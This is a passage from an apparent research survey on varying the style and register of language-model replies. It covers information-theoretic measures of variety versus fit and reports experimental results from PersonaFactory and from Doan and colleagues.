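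The 12 assistant styles added much less. They made Llama's style slightly more varied and Apertus's less varied, although they had been easy to see in the data. In an earlier pilot, a judge recognized the intended style in 66.8% of replies written with both instructions and 25.4% of those written with just the user's description. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between the last two rows may be due to chance.

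It is also unclear whether people would prefer the varied replies. A model judge chose the second version over the first in 57.0% of comparisons for Llama and 66.3% for Apertus. When Doan and colleagues adjusted for length, these figures fell to 48.8% and 52.1%. The adjustment is unreliable because the replies in the second version were less than half as long as those in the first.

### Variety and fit

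All of these remedies can make answers vary without making them suit the situation. Information theory separates the two. If S is the register of an answer and X is the situation, then

H(S) = I(S; X) + H(S | X)

The left side is the total variety of register, measured as entropy. The first term on the right is the part that depends on the situation, and the second is the variety that remains when the situation stays the same. Suppose half of all requests are for medical advice and half are for rhymes, and a model has two registers, detailed and plain:

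| Model | Detailed medical answers | Detailed rhymes | Total variety | Part that depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Adaptive | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A measure of diversity across prompts that uses one answer per prompt would give the random and adaptive models the same score, even though half of the random model's rhymes have the wrong register. Researchers need several answers to each prompt to tell the two models apart.

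DivPO and the numbered roles compare answers to the same request, so they can directly increase only the second term. This works for ideas, since a birthday rhyme can be about almost anything. But if the measure of difference included register, the reward would favor writing some of the rhymes as leaflets, and only the quality threshold would prevent this. Verbalized sampling leaves the reader to choose among the five answers. Annotation-anchored training could in principle increase the first term, because the model chooses its tags after reading the request. If the tags named a register, a model that had read many nursery rhymes would rarely choose the clinical leaflet tag for a birthday rhyme.

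PersonaFactory found that models with more varied styles did not always match the user's style better. Among the Llama models, the one trained on replies written without a description of the user had the least varied style but matched the user's formality best. The correlation between the formality of the user's message and that of the reply was 0.51 for this model, 0.37 for the model trained on replies written with the description, and 0.43 for the model trained on replies written with both the description and the assistant style. This last model matched the user's emoji use and message length most closely.

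Doan and colleagues also compared assistant styles chosen to suit the user with styles chosen at random. A model judge rated the matched style as better suited to the user in 60% of comparisons. But replies in the matched style were no better than those from a model given only the description of the user, so a capable model may need information about its reader more than a set of styles to choose from.

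An assigned style can also conflict with what the situation requires. Doan and colleagues took 200 conversations whose system prompts set a rule that a program could check, such as a three-sentence limit or a ban on markdown. Replies followed the rule 86% of the time without an assigned style and 58% with one. Putting the system prompt last and stating that it overrode the style raised the rate with a style only to 66%, so the researchers did not restyle conversations that had a system prompt.
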